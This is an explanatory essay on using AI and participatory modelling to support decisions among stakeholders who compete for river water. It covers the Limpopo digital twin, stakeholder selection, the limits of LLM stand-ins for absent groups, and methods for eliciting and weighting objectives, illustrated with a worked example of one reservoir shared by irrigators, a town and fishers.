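# Building AI decision support for stakeholders with conflicting interests

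## What these tools do and what participatory modelling is

The Limpopo River rises in South Africa, runs along the borders of Botswana and Zimbabwe, and reaches the Indian Ocean in Mozambique. About 18 million people in the four countries depend on its basin for household water, farming and industry, according to *Limpopo River Basin* by the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research organisation. Overuse and drought often leave too little water for everyone. Water that an upstream irrigator pumps in a dry year does not reach a town or fishery downstream, and each government keeps its own records of how much water was available.

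A decision-support tool is software that informs a choice of this kind by predicting, comparing or proposing options, while people keep the decision. It can give them a common estimate of consequences, such as how many hectares farmers can irrigate, and whether the river below keeps enough flow for fish, if a dam releases a given amount of water in September. *Capacity-Building Workshop Part 1* (Ghosh, Retief and Garcia Andarcia, 2025) describes such a tool for the Limpopo, a "digital twin", which is a continually updated computer replica of the basin that combines satellite images, sensor readings and simulations of river flow. At a number of sites, it compares the river's natural flow, its present flow and its environmental flow, meaning the flow that the river's ecology requires. Users see a colour-coded alert where the present flow falls short of the environmental flow.

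This at least gives officials from four countries the same numbers to argue over. They can still disagree about whether to cut irrigation to restore the flow, and the required flow itself depends on a judgement about how much of the river's life to protect. Better information may not help much. Basco Carrera and Mendoza write in *Collaborative modelling* that when the United States and Canada were negotiating over the levels of the Great Lakes, experts from both countries supplied a great deal of information, which seemed to hinder the decision. The problem was the conflict among at least five sectors, spread over two nations, a dozen states and provinces, and tribal and city governments.

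### Three jobs for AI

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) sorts the uses of AI in sustainability research into data collection, predictive modelling and decision-making. For disputes among stakeholders (people or groups that affect a decision or are affected by it), a slightly different division into predicting outcomes, proposing plans and handling what people say works better. Each of these uses goes wrong in different ways.

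Prediction is the easiest of these to check. The model takes a plan and some assumed weather and predicts the consequences, which can later be compared with what happened in the river. But its errors may be largest in extreme years, when disputes over water are worst. Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought* (2026) quotes a researcher, Ramseyer, who explains that forecasters run AI weather models alongside physics-based ones because the AI models generally make larger errors on the most extreme events.

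A tool that proposes plans starts instead from what people say they want. An algorithm tries out many plans and keeps the ones that best meet that standard. Daily Pakistan (2025) reported that IWMI and the University of Manchester had launched an AI-driven allocation and planning tool for the Indus basin, intended to optimise the management of an irrigation network that serves more than 238 million people. Whether a plan from such a tool is right depends on how much one district's crops count against another's, or against electricity, so no later measurement could confirm it the way a river gauge can confirm a flow forecast. Somebody has to decide how much each counts before the search begins.

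The third job belongs mostly to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can interview, summarise, write code and negotiate in ordinary language. *WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Garcia Andarcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest example, an assistant that IWMI and Microsoft Research developed for the Limpopo basin. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in policy documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. It also uses tool-calling, which lets the model request current river data from other programs. A water manager can type a question about reservoir levels in English or Portuguese and get an answer without knowing how the data are stored.

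In that case the person asking also judges the answer. An LLM that interviews a fisher and writes down what the fisher wants is riskier, because its summary may be used at a meeting in place of the fisher's own account, and no one there could notice a mistake in it.

### Two tools from 2026

IWMI's MaiWater AI aims to strengthen water management across river basins that countries share, according to the title of *MaiWater AI to strengthen water management across transboundary river basins*, published by CGIAR, the agricultural research network to which IWMI belongs. It is probably the same project as "Water AI", which IWMI introduced to the Limpopo states at a workshop in Mozambique in April. WaterTech Online's *AI-powered tools to manage water in Africa* describes Water AI as a global simulation of rivers with AI calibration, meaning that an AI system adjusts the simulation until it matches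 past rainfall and river flow as closely as possible. Users can then simulate what would happen under other conditions, which makes Water AI a predicting tool. Its first real-world test is on the Limpopo.

At the April workshop, technical representatives of the four states worked out together which scenarios the project should run first. This gave them real influence, since people cannot discuss the results of a scenario that nobody has run. But they attended on behalf of their states, not as irrigators, fishers or others who live with the river.

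An earlier workshop on the digital twin, held in Gaborone in June 2025, gives some idea of how far participation had widened. Ghosh and colleagues count local communities among the twin's main users, along with the states' representatives. The listening session, however, dealt with water managers' difficulties: datasets scattered across institutions, incompatible formats, slow checking of field data, and too few people able to analyse satellite products. Participants asked how often the platform's data change and whether they could add local datasets. They also discussed how to make the technology accessible to rural people with little schooling. IWMI and the Limpopo Watercourse Commission, the four states' joint body, signed an agreement to bring measurements by community volunteers into the twin. These steps may improve the tool and give communities a role in measuring the water, but they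 don't give them a role in deciding what it is used for.

The other example concerns farms and chip factories, which both need a great deal of water. In *As National Drought Deepens, a New AI Model Helps Balance Water Demands*, Bittner describes a model from Virginia Tech, where a team under Feras Batarseh analysed semiconductor facilities, irrigation patterns and indicators of water stress in all 50 US states. The model links water availability, crop needs, growth in chip-making and regional basins as causes and effects. An ordinary predictive model might show that irrigation is shrinking wherever chip plants are expanding, but not whether the plants caused it. A causal model is meant to estimate what would change if a plant opened, which is closer to what an official deciding on a permit needs to know. Its estimates depend on assumptions about what causes what, and data alone are rarely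 enough to settle those assumptions.

According to Cardinal News' *Virginia Tech researchers' AI model is meant to manage water use* (2026), the team wanted to give policymakers a way to manage the competition for water. These accounts describe farmers and chip makers as users whose demand the researchers measured, not as people who helped build the model. That seems reasonable for a national map of where conflict is likely. It would be a weak basis for settling a dispute in a single basin, where a farmer might object that the model has the wrong crop in the wrong month and want it corrected.

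### Participatory modelling

Participatory modelling means building and using a model together with the people whose situation it describes. It grew out of a failure to involve those people in modelling. In conventional river planning, Basco Carrera and Mendoza write, experts build models separately from stakeholder consultations, and the two processes meet only when the experts collect data and when they present results. By then stakeholders can do little except accept or reject a "black box". Jerome Delli Priscoli, a water planner who contributed a note to their paper, recalls technically excellent models that stakeholders rejected because they could not follow how the models were built or, more often, because they opposed the builders' values. Sometimes the opponents produced a model of their own, leaving the planners with "duelling models" as well as the original dispute.

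*Tools and methods in participatory modeling* (Voinov, Jenni et al., 2018) defines participatory modelling as a learning process in which participants formulate a problem together, describe it in a model, use the model to develop and test solutions, and act on what they find. The definition covers both single-loop learning, such as adjusting the dates on which a dam releases water until farmers reach a fixed crop target, and double-loop learning, in which the group comes to doubt the target itself. Voinov and colleagues also count the modellers as stakeholders because they have interests and biases of their own. The same surely applies to people who build or configure AI systems.

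Companion modelling is a branch of participatory modelling that researchers at CIRAD, a French centre for agricultural research in the tropics, developed with partner institutes from the 1990s on. It alternates role-playing games, simulations and fieldwork. In the version that Voinov and colleagues outline, workshop participants first name the actors, the resources, the dynamics (how things change over time) and the interactions between them. The modellers turn this into an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate actors, such as farming households, who follow rules and affect each other. The participants then criticise the simulation, and the modellers revise it. In an early project on irrigation schemes in the Senegal River valley, Olivier Barreteau and colleagues turned their simulation into a game so that farmers could experience its rules as players and dispute them. Playing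 a part also gives people some distance from a painful quarrel, and they may bring up things in the game that they would not say in a negotiation. Two projects in Thailand tested how well this works when some players have much more power than others.

Shared vision planning stays closer to official decisions. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that runs many of the country's dams, developed it during a national study of drought planning after the dry year of 1988. Stakeholders, experts and officials build one model and use it to compare plans, as they later did for Lake Ontario's water levels. Peru adopted the method after a new water law in 2009. Basco Carrera and Mendoza report that planners applied it over 24 months in six basins along the dry Pacific coast. Stakeholders set the objectives for measuring success, model builders took direction from stakeholders and decision-makers,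 and a river basin council formally approved each phase. Basco Carrera and Mendoza add that the method is meant to improve the scientific information that goes into the politics, not to replace politics.

A sponsor commissions and pays for a tool. In the Peruvian case, the main sponsor was the government, with loans from two development banks. An operator configures and runs the tool, including an AI model's instructions and data. IWMI is the operator of the Limpopo twin. A facilitator is the person or system that designs and runs the discussion among stakeholders. Any of them, or a strong participant, may bend the shared process or tool to its own interest, which is called capture.

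Basco Carrera and Mendoza are practitioners recommending their own approach (Mendoza works for the Corps), and their cases have no comparison group, so they offer limited evidence that it works. The published record probably also leans towards favourable results. Voinov and colleagues reviewed 180 papers on participatory modelling and found none in which a team had tried one modelling method and then switched to another. They suspect a general reluctance to report failures, though switching is also expensive.

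In 1990, Daniel Fiorino, a scholar of environmental policy, set out three kinds of reason for involving the public, which depend on different evidence. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision they had a part in, which makes it easier to carry out. The substantive reason is that they know things the experts do not, such as which side channel dries out first, and this knowledge improves the decision. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in what affects them, even if their involvement slows the process and does not improve the decision.

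These reasons don't always apply together. A sponsor who cares only about acceptance can stop listening as soon as the protests stop. Satellites and sensors can supply some of the knowledge that planners once had to get from farmers, which weakens the substantive reason but not the normative one. Ghosh and colleagues report that leaders of both organisations at the Gaborone workshop hoped community data would make assessments of the basin more accurate and more legitimate. The hope for accuracy is substantive. The hope for legitimacy is instrumental if legitimacy just means that people go along with the result, and normative only if communities can change it.

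Participation also has drawbacks. It takes time, and since no process can include everybody, someone has to decide whom to leave out. Voinov and colleagues warn that the choice of modelling method can itself give some participants more influence and others less, and that those who lose influence often had little to begin with.

### Four plans for one reservoir

In an invented example for comparing methods, irrigators, a town and fishers depend on the same reservoir. Each has an objective, something it wants more or less of: crop income for the irrigators, reliable supply for the town, and fish habitat for the fishers. A model cannot represent habitat directly, so it uses a performance indicator, a measured quantity that stands for the objective, such as the number of days the river keeps its environmental flow. Each party looks at the predicted indicators for four plans and scores each plan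 from 0, the worst outcome it can imagine for itself, to 100, the best.

| Plan | Irrigators | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 90 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 55 |

All four plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that within this set, no party can do better without another doing worse. D comes closest to failing this test. Moving from D to B gives the irrigators 15 more points and the town 5 more, but the fishers lose 5, so D remains efficient. The test would eliminate a fifth plan with scores of 50, 50 and 45, because all three parties would prefer B. Since it eliminates none of the four plans in the table, the parties need some other way to choose.

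One way is to use an aggregation rule, a formula or voting method that turns several parties' preferences into one ranking or choice. Such a rule may use weights, which set how much a given change in one objective counts against changes in others. Another way is to bargain. Much then depends on each party's fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiation texts call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The table does not include the parties' fallbacks.

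Many of these methods also assume that scores can be compared between parties. The Pareto test does not need this assumption, because it uses only each party's own ranking of the plans. Adding up scores assumes that a point is worth the same whoever gains or loses it. In the move from A to B, the irrigators lose 30 points, the town loses 20 and the fishers gain 40, so the total falls by 10 and A looks better. If a fisher's point is really worth one and a half of anyone else's, the gain counts as 60 and B looks better. Calling D the equal plan compares levels rather than changes, and assumes that an irrigator at 55 is about as well off as a fisher at 55.

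The worked example assumes both that points are worth the same and that equal scores mean equal satisfaction, and there are good grounds to dispute this. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Even if that goes too far, the scores at the reservoir are hard to compare. Both groups use a scale from 0 to 100, but a score of 0 may mean a bad year with insurance for the irrigators and giving up fishing for the fishers. Converting everything into money does not solve the problem, because what people would pay to keep something depends on how much money they have. Still, officials who divide scarce water have to make some comparison of this kind, openly or not, and writing down the scores at least gives the fishers something to object to.

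## Deciding who is represented and who speaks for them

The fishers at the invented reservoir can object to their scores only because somebody gave them a column in the table. Stakeholder analysis is how organisers decide who gets a column. *Who's in and why?* (Reed, Graves and colleagues, 2009) reviews its use in managing natural resources and reports that projects often pick their stakeholders ad hoc. The method developed in business, where firms used it to win over, neutralise or defeat whoever could hurt them. Development workers later used it to find people without influence and include them. The steps are much the same either way, so knowing that a project did a stakeholder analysis reveals little about whom the analysis was meant to help.

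### Listing and sorting the parties

The analysis begins with a list of the stakeholders. Reed and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the list depends on what the issue is, and a fair statement of the issue depends on who helps to write it. If the issue is how to share the stored water, the list may include only the irrigators and the town. If the issue is how to run the river, the list should also include the fishers and probably people at the estuary. Usually the team in charge settles both the issue and the list alone. Reed and colleagues describe a slower way, in which the team holds a few exploratory interviews, then group discussions, then more interviews, and revises both as it goes.

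Interviewers can also ask each person to name others, which is called snowball sampling. It finds people quickly, but mostly within the social circle where it started, so interviews that begin in the irrigation office may never reach a fisher. Open invitations, census records and accounts of past events can fill some of the gaps. For example, someone can probably name the people who complained the last time the river ran dry.

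The team then places each party on a grid by how much the decision affects it and how much influence it has. Parties high on both, such as the irrigators and the town, are "key players". "Context setters" have influence but little at stake, like a finance ministry that could cancel the dam's budget. "Subjects", probably including the fishers, have a lot at stake but little influence. The rest are the "crowd", whom organisers using this method can largely ignore.

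Many versions of the grid label the first axis "interest", which can mean either having a stake or paying attention. A fishing family two days' travel away may never have heard of the plans. Judged by attention, it belongs in the crowd, even if plan A would end its livelihood. Reed and colleagues warn that researchers often fill in such grids without asking the people concerned, and that the grids tend to turn up the "usual suspects". One alternative, called "radical transactiveness", starts by seeking out people who are remote, poor, isolated or uninterested.

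Young (2025) argues similarly in *Participatory AI?* that AI projects should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm. She worries that randomly sampling the public, as citizens' assemblies do, can dilute these people's concerns. A random panel can also miss a small group entirely. If one resident in a hundred fishes, a random panel of 50 residents will include no fishers about three times in five. The advantage of random selection is that no organiser chooses the members, whereas somebody has to judge who is "most affected". For a river, it seems sensible to guarantee seats to the small groups with most to lose and to choose members of the general public by lot.

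Some parties on the list will include people with different interests. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas et al., 2026) describes the basin of the Longaví River in central Chile, where the government proposes a large new reservoir. Nearly 80% of the farmers there have less than 12 hectares, and they share 22 canals with much larger producers. Farms at the head of a canal get water first and less reaches those further down, so two neighbours with the same crop can want different things from the reservoir. A single seat for "farmers" would probably go to someone with a large farm near the head of a canal.

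Grouping stakeholders by occupation and farm size misses some differences of opinion. In Q methodology, people sort a set of statements by how much they agree with each, and the analyst groups people who sorted them similarly. This may show that a few irrigators think more like the fishers than like other irrigators.

### Leaving out the fishers

Suppose the organisers put the fishers in the crowd, do not invite them, and then add up the remaining scores in the table of four plans.

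| Plan | All three parties | Without the fishers | Fishers counted as two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 180 | 200 |
| B | 180 | 130 | 230 |
| C | 185 | 95 | 275 |
| D | 165 | 110 | 220 |

With everyone present, A beats C by 5 points, which is close enough to argue about. Without the fishers, A beats the new runner-up, B, by 50 points, and C drops from second place to last. The remaining groups, the irrigators and the town, both give A their highest score, so A becomes the only Pareto-efficient plan. The minutes would accurately record a unanimous choice by a wide margin, but nobody could tell from the numbers that a group was missing.

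Organisers can test for this by removing each party in turn. Without the town, for example, C wins by 10 points, so the ranking depends on who is included. But the test works only for parties that already have scores, so it cannot detect a group that nobody thought of.

The last column shows the reverse problem. Here the river and estuary fishers each have a column, with the same scores, and C wins by 45. Splitting groups is good practice, but if the total adds one score per party, each split also gives the divided group an extra vote. The organisers need to set the number of speakers separately from the weight of each group. For instance, two fishers' delegates could share the weight of one.

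### Choosing someone to speak

Few groups can attend as a whole, so most need representatives. Reed and colleagues suggest social network analysis as one way to choose them. It maps who talks to, trusts or advises whom. A well-connected fisher will probably know what other fishers think, but is not thereby obliged to pass on their views or to go back and explain a concession to them.

That obligation is called downward accountability, a representative's duty to answer to the people represented. Those people must be able to find out what their delegate agreed to, ask for reasons, and replace a delegate who gave away too much. In a 1999 comparison of decentralisation in South Asia and West Africa, Arun Agrawal and Jesse Ribot argued that handing powers to local bodies does little for local people unless those bodies answer to them. Many representatives instead answer to whoever appointed them.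 The technical delegates at the Limpopo workshop, for example, answered to four governments. In one of the Thai companion-modelling projects, village leaders tried to keep poor farmers out of the process altogether.

A legal mandate does not guarantee accountability either. On the Longaví, a water users' organisation, the Junta de Vigilancia, is legally responsible for allocating water among its members. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 293 of these users, in which 57% called the organisation "not at all present" in their area and only 13% called it very present. Even so, 78% agreed that taking part in it brings benefits. The survey measured presence rather than accountability, but it is hard for users to hold an organisation to account if they never see it. If the Junta represented farmers in a negotiation, many might not know that anyone had spoken for them.

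### Parties who cannot attend

Reed and colleagues allow stakeholders to include non-humans and people not yet born. Neither group can choose a delegate, so someone else has to act as their proxy.

The law can appoint a guardian for those who cannot speak for themselves. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, represented by two people, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and one by the Crown. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. Role-play is a lighter method. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, while other groups planned as themselves, and the two kinds of group set different priorities. Planners can also do without a speaker and fix a limit in advance, such as an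 environmental flow that no plan may breach. This prevents the protected interest from being negotiated away, but it also rules out sensible trades.

Users who live far away can speak for themselves if they are given an invitation, a translator and bus fare. Having a proxy speak for them is a second-best solution, and sometimes an excuse for not inviting them.

Fish and future people cannot complain about their proxy, so the proxy has to be accountable to somebody else, such as a court, a parliament or a tribe with long ties to the river. Even so, a weak proxy may be better than none. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues simulated the reservoir debate with about a hundred LLM agents playing farmers, officials and a forestry company. Environmental arguments made up 1% of the total, and 4% in the runs that included an environmental organisation. This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote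 the organisation's concerns into its instructions, but it fits the ordinary experience that people rarely raise a concern when it is nobody's job to do so.

### AI stand-ins

An organiser who cannot get fishers to a meeting can now ask an LLM to answer as a fisher would. These stand-ins imitate either a typical member of a group, based on a short description, or a particular person, based on that person's earlier answers. Researchers call the second kind digital twins, though they have little in common with the Limpopo twin. Companies already sell "synthetic audiences" to predict how the public will react to a proposal. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of LLM agents in town planning, cautions that nobody has shown that such audiences reproduce the range of preferences real people express.

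Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested stand-ins for groups. They gave an LLM 640 invented Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had it answer as each one, choosing between two policies on eight questions from national surveys. The stand-ins' answers differed from the real group's by 29 percentage points on average. Where the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the stand-ins matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in the other 10. They were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two stand-ins with the same sex, age, education and region chose an identical pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. Five other models did about as badly on the basic comparison with the real group's answers.

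*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model hundreds of a person's past answers, rather than only their demographics, had almost no effect on how accurately it predicted their new ones. The study built digital twins of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy was scored by how close the twin's answer came to the person's on the scale, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, and a model that knew only each person's demographics scored 0.746. The measure is forgiving, since random guesses scored 0.629. The extra answers helped somewhat more in predicting who would score higher than whom, but the average correlation between twins and people was still only 0.20.

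Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers later reran their simulations of these people with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and checked how often it gave the same answer as the person on a long-running national survey. Given only demographics, it matched 60.4% of answers, barely better than always guessing the most common one. Given the interview and the other survey answers, it matched 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own first answers.

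Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other survey answers, whereas Peng and colleagues included new topics and new designs. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for a polling firm by Morris, Leff and Enns, found a similar pattern. Their simulation came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Both sides have an interest in the result, since the firm relies on real respondents and three of the researchers behind the Stanford interviews founded a company that sells simulations. Even so, a choice among four plans for one reservoir is very different from a much-polled question.

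Park and colleagues tested simulations on games played for real money, in which people decide how much to share or contribute to a common pot. The interviews did not help here, and none of the prompted simulations predicted individual choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. This may be the result that matters most for water, because giving up water in a dry year looks more like one of these games than like an opinion survey.

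### Whom the stand-ins get wrong

Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an earlier Brazilian experiment, first published in 2024, in which six models, all now old, predicted how 267 people would choose between policy proposals. All six were also more accurate for people with a college education than for those without, and for liberals than for conservatives.

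Richer data can shrink these gaps. In the Stanford study, the accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 with interviews and surveys, no larger than the gap in how consistently the people themselves answered. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. Only 2.3% of the sample had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and every interview was in English. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the people an organiser is most tempted to simulate, such as a fisher with little schooling who speaks a minority language.

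Letting the stand-ins talk to each other does not correct their errors. Jang and colleagues put them in groups of six to debate, and between 35 and 50% changed sides. But when the researchers reran the debates with each agent unable to see what the others had written, the groups' final positions were nearly the same. The researchers then built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The real panel ended with 59% in favour of finishing them, but the simulated panel ended with a majority against under all six models.

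This makes the main result of the Longaví simulation hard to interpret. In all four versions, support for the reservoir fell from about 41% to zero within 7 to 14 simulated months. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues acknowledge that their model may simply lean towards criticism of large infrastructure. Rerunning the simulation with agents that cannot communicate with each other would be an easy way to test this.

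### When a stand-in is useful

The best case for stand-ins is rehearsal, where a wrong answer does little damage. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with emergency planners on a simulated campus gathering that eventually had 13,000 agents. The simulation helped the planners improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, but they did not use it for forecasts. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that let users take the roles of different stakeholders. One user, playing a researcher, recommended technically sound policies and then watched competing lobbies steer the outcome away from them. This resembles the role-playing in companion modelling, but without farmers in the room to point out when the game's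 rules are wrong. An engineer could still practise with simulated fishers to prepare better questions for the real meeting.

Stand-ins are also cheap, and they can make a small sample more informative. In the Brazilian experiment, the choices of a random 5% of participants explained only about 30% of the variation in the whole group's ranking of proposals. Adding one model's predictions for some of the other participants raised the figure to about 75%. But this figure concerns the average of the whole group, so it could stay high even if a small minority's views were lost.

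The saving is smaller for the twins that work best, because they depend on long interviews with the people they imitate. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. The twins kept most of their gain in accuracy when a random 80% of each transcript was removed, so a shorter interview might be enough. But a team that can interview a fisher for half an hour could ask the fisher about the four plans directly.

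A stand-in that gets the fishers' views slightly wrong can also do more harm than leaving them out, because they then appear to be represented. Suppose it gives A 25 instead of 10 and C 75 instead of 90. A would then lead by 25 points instead of 5. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of how modellers use LLMs, warns that LLMs may under-represent minority views and miss differences in power, and advises modellers to check the output with real stakeholders.

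Simulating stakeholders also raises the question of their consent. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about people whom AI systems affect only indirectly. They describe three conditions for meaningful participation, each depending on the one before: people must be informed, be free to refuse, and have real control. If an organiser simulates fishers without telling them, even the first condition is not met. The Stanford participants did consent, but only to academic research, so a water agency could not use their twins.

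Better models may reduce the errors, but greater accuracy would not settle who answers for what a stand-in says. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) treat a digital representative as successful if the decision process produces the same outcome as it would with the real person taking part. A good enough twin is a representative by that standard, but not by the standard of downward accountability, because the fishers cannot question it about a concession or vote it out, and the operator who wrote its instructions owes them nothing. The objection is weaker when the fishers commission the twin themselves, read what it says and can switch it off, as people might with AI agents that bargain for them, because the twin is then closer to a delegate with written instructions.

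## Eliciting objectives that people dispute

Asking the irrigators, the town and the fishers directly what they want usually produces demands. The irrigators say that the dam must stay full until September, and the fishers say that it must release water in April. In their 1981 negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury called such demands positions and the reasons behind them interests. These two positions conflict because the dam can't both keep the water and release it, but the interests behind them may conflict less. If the irrigators want a full dam because their maize needs water in August, a modest release in April with a guaranteed supply in August might suit both groups.

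### From demands to objectives

In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued that people should work out what they care about before they look at the available plans, because anyone who starts from four plans tends to notice only how those four differ. An interviewer using his method asks why each thing a person asks for matters. For example, an irrigator wants a full dam so they can water in August, and wants to water in August to bring in the maize and earn an income. If the irrigator then says that income simply matters, the interviewer has found a fundamental objective, something the person wants for its own sake in this decision. A full dam and water in August are means objectives, which matter because they lead to income.

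Means objectives help people invent plans. Once the irrigators have said that they need water in August, someone may think of lining the canals or planting a crop that ripens earlier. Fundamental objectives are for comparing plans, because a table that scored both "full dam" (a means) and "crop income" (the end it serves) would count the same interest twice.

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) points out that people differ in what they treat as a means and what they treat as an end. One fisher may fish for the money and accept a factory job that pays as well, while another may come from a family that has always fished the river, which no job would replace. If the interviewer assumes that fishing is only a source of income, the model will treat a cash payment as full compensation if the river dies.

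People also leave objectives out, even when nobody is hurrying or arguing with them. Bond and colleagues ran three experiments with business students, each about a real choice the students had made or were about to make. They asked the students to write down every objective that mattered to them. They then asked them to tick the objectives that mattered on a master list of about 30, and to mark which of these they had already written down.

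| Choice | Students | Relevant objectives named unprompted | Relevant objectives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students missed slightly more than half of their objectives. In the second experiment, 35% did not name the objective they ranked first a week later, and 79% missed at least one of their top five. The internship students did no better, although they had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

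The internship students probably ticked some objectives just because they looked sensible on a printed list. But when they later rated each objective from 1 to 9, they gave those they had missed an average of 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had named. They were not rating everything highly, because an irrelevant objective that the researchers had added got 2.9. Bond and colleagues found the same shortfall among executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives. Someone who has been arguing about one river for twenty years may forget less than a student choosing an internship, though arguing for more water can also narrow what people think about.

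Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested remedies in a second set of experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*. People named more objectives when they saw the names of categories, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. Bond and colleagues attributed the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the kinds of thing that might matter, and not thinking hard enough within each kind.

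At the reservoir, a facilitator could ask each fisher to list their objectives alone, then offer headings such as income, health, access to the bank and the next generation, and then warn that most people miss about half of their objectives. A ready-made list should come last, because its author can steer people towards some objectives and away from others. It would help to build that list from what all the parties have already said, so that the town's engineers are not its only authors.

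### What a public meeting hides

Eliciting objectives is harder in a village hall, where a few people do most of the talking and everyone can see who is listening. A tenant who rents land from the largest irrigator is unlikely to complain there about the irrigator's pump. In one of the Thai companion-modelling projects, two women reversed their position in the plenary session. A private interview can bring out what people won't say in front of those they depend on, and it gives the interviewer time to ask why. But nobody else hears the answer or can challenge it. The facilitator can present the objectives to the meeting anonymously, but in a village of thirty households a remark about one pump may still identify the speaker.

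Card ranking is quicker. Each person gets cards that each name or picture one objective, and puts them in order before any discussion. In a version that Jean Simos developed for environmental decisions around 1990, people can also insert blank cards to show a larger gap between objectives. Suppose a fisher puts boat access at the bottom, then low licence fees, then a blank card, then habitat at the top. The three objectives are in places 1, 2 and 4 from the bottom, which add up to 7, so their weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The cards record the priorities of people who would never have spoken and show disagreements inside a group that sends a single speaker to the meeting, but they do not record the reasons for those priorities.

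In 1935, William Stephenson proposed Q methodology, a statement-sorting method that can group people across occupations. The researcher collects what people say about the dispute in interviews, meetings and newspapers, and picks a few dozen statements that cover the range of views, such as "The town should fix its leaks before anyone else gives up water." Each participant places the statements on a grid that runs from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The grid has few places at the ends and many in the middle, so nobody can agree strongly with everything.

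The analyst then correlates people with each other, where an ordinary survey analysis would correlate the questions. Take a small grid for nine statements, with one place at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at +1 and one at +2. For this grid, the correlation between two people is

r = 1 − Σd² / 24

where d is the difference between the places that the two people gave to the same statement. Identical sorts give 1 and exactly opposite sorts give −1. Two people who differ by one place on six statements and agree on the other three have a correlation of 1 − 6/24, or 0.75. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding groups of things that vary together, then picks out clusters of people with similar sorts, and the typical sort of each cluster describes a point of view.

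A meeting with one table per occupation could easily miss a view that people at several tables share. But Q methodology does not show how many people in the basin hold each view, because researchers usually recruit a few dozen participants for their variety. It can also find only the views that people can express with the chosen statements.

### Turning importance into numbers

Suppose the parties have agreed on three objectives: crop income, reliable supply for the town, and fish habitat. The usual way to combine them is the additive value formula:

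V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here a is a plan, vᵢ(a) is its score on objective i, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The weights add up to 1. The scores can come from the table of four plans, where each party's column represents that party's objective.

Analysts can use swing weighting to find the weights for each objective. They ask people about particular changes, because "How important is fish habitat?" has no clear meaning until people know how much habitat is at stake.

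1. For each objective, the facilitator describes what scores of 0 and 100 stand for. Suppose these are crop income of $2 million and $10 million a year, 90 days of water rationing and none, and 100 and 300 days a year of environmental flow.
2. The participants imagine a plan that scores 0 on everything. They may raise one objective to 100, and they choose which. That swing gets 100 points. Suppose they choose habitat.
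3. They compare each of the other swings with the first. If raising crop income from $2 million to $10 million seems three-quarters as valuable as the habitat swing, it gets 75 points. Suppose ending the rationing also gets 75.
4. The facilitator divides each number by the total of 250, which gives weights of 0.3 for crops, 0.3 for the town and 0.4 for habitat.

| Plan | Value with equal weights | Value with swing weights |
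|---|---|---|
| A | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| B | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| C | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| D | 55.0 | 55.0 |

With equal weights, A is the best plan. With the swing weights, C wins and A drops to third. But if crops and the town had each received 95 points instead of 75, A would still have won, by about a quarter of a point. Few people could say with confidence whether a swing is worth 75 points or 95, so a facilitator should report both the winning plan and the weights at which a different plan would win.

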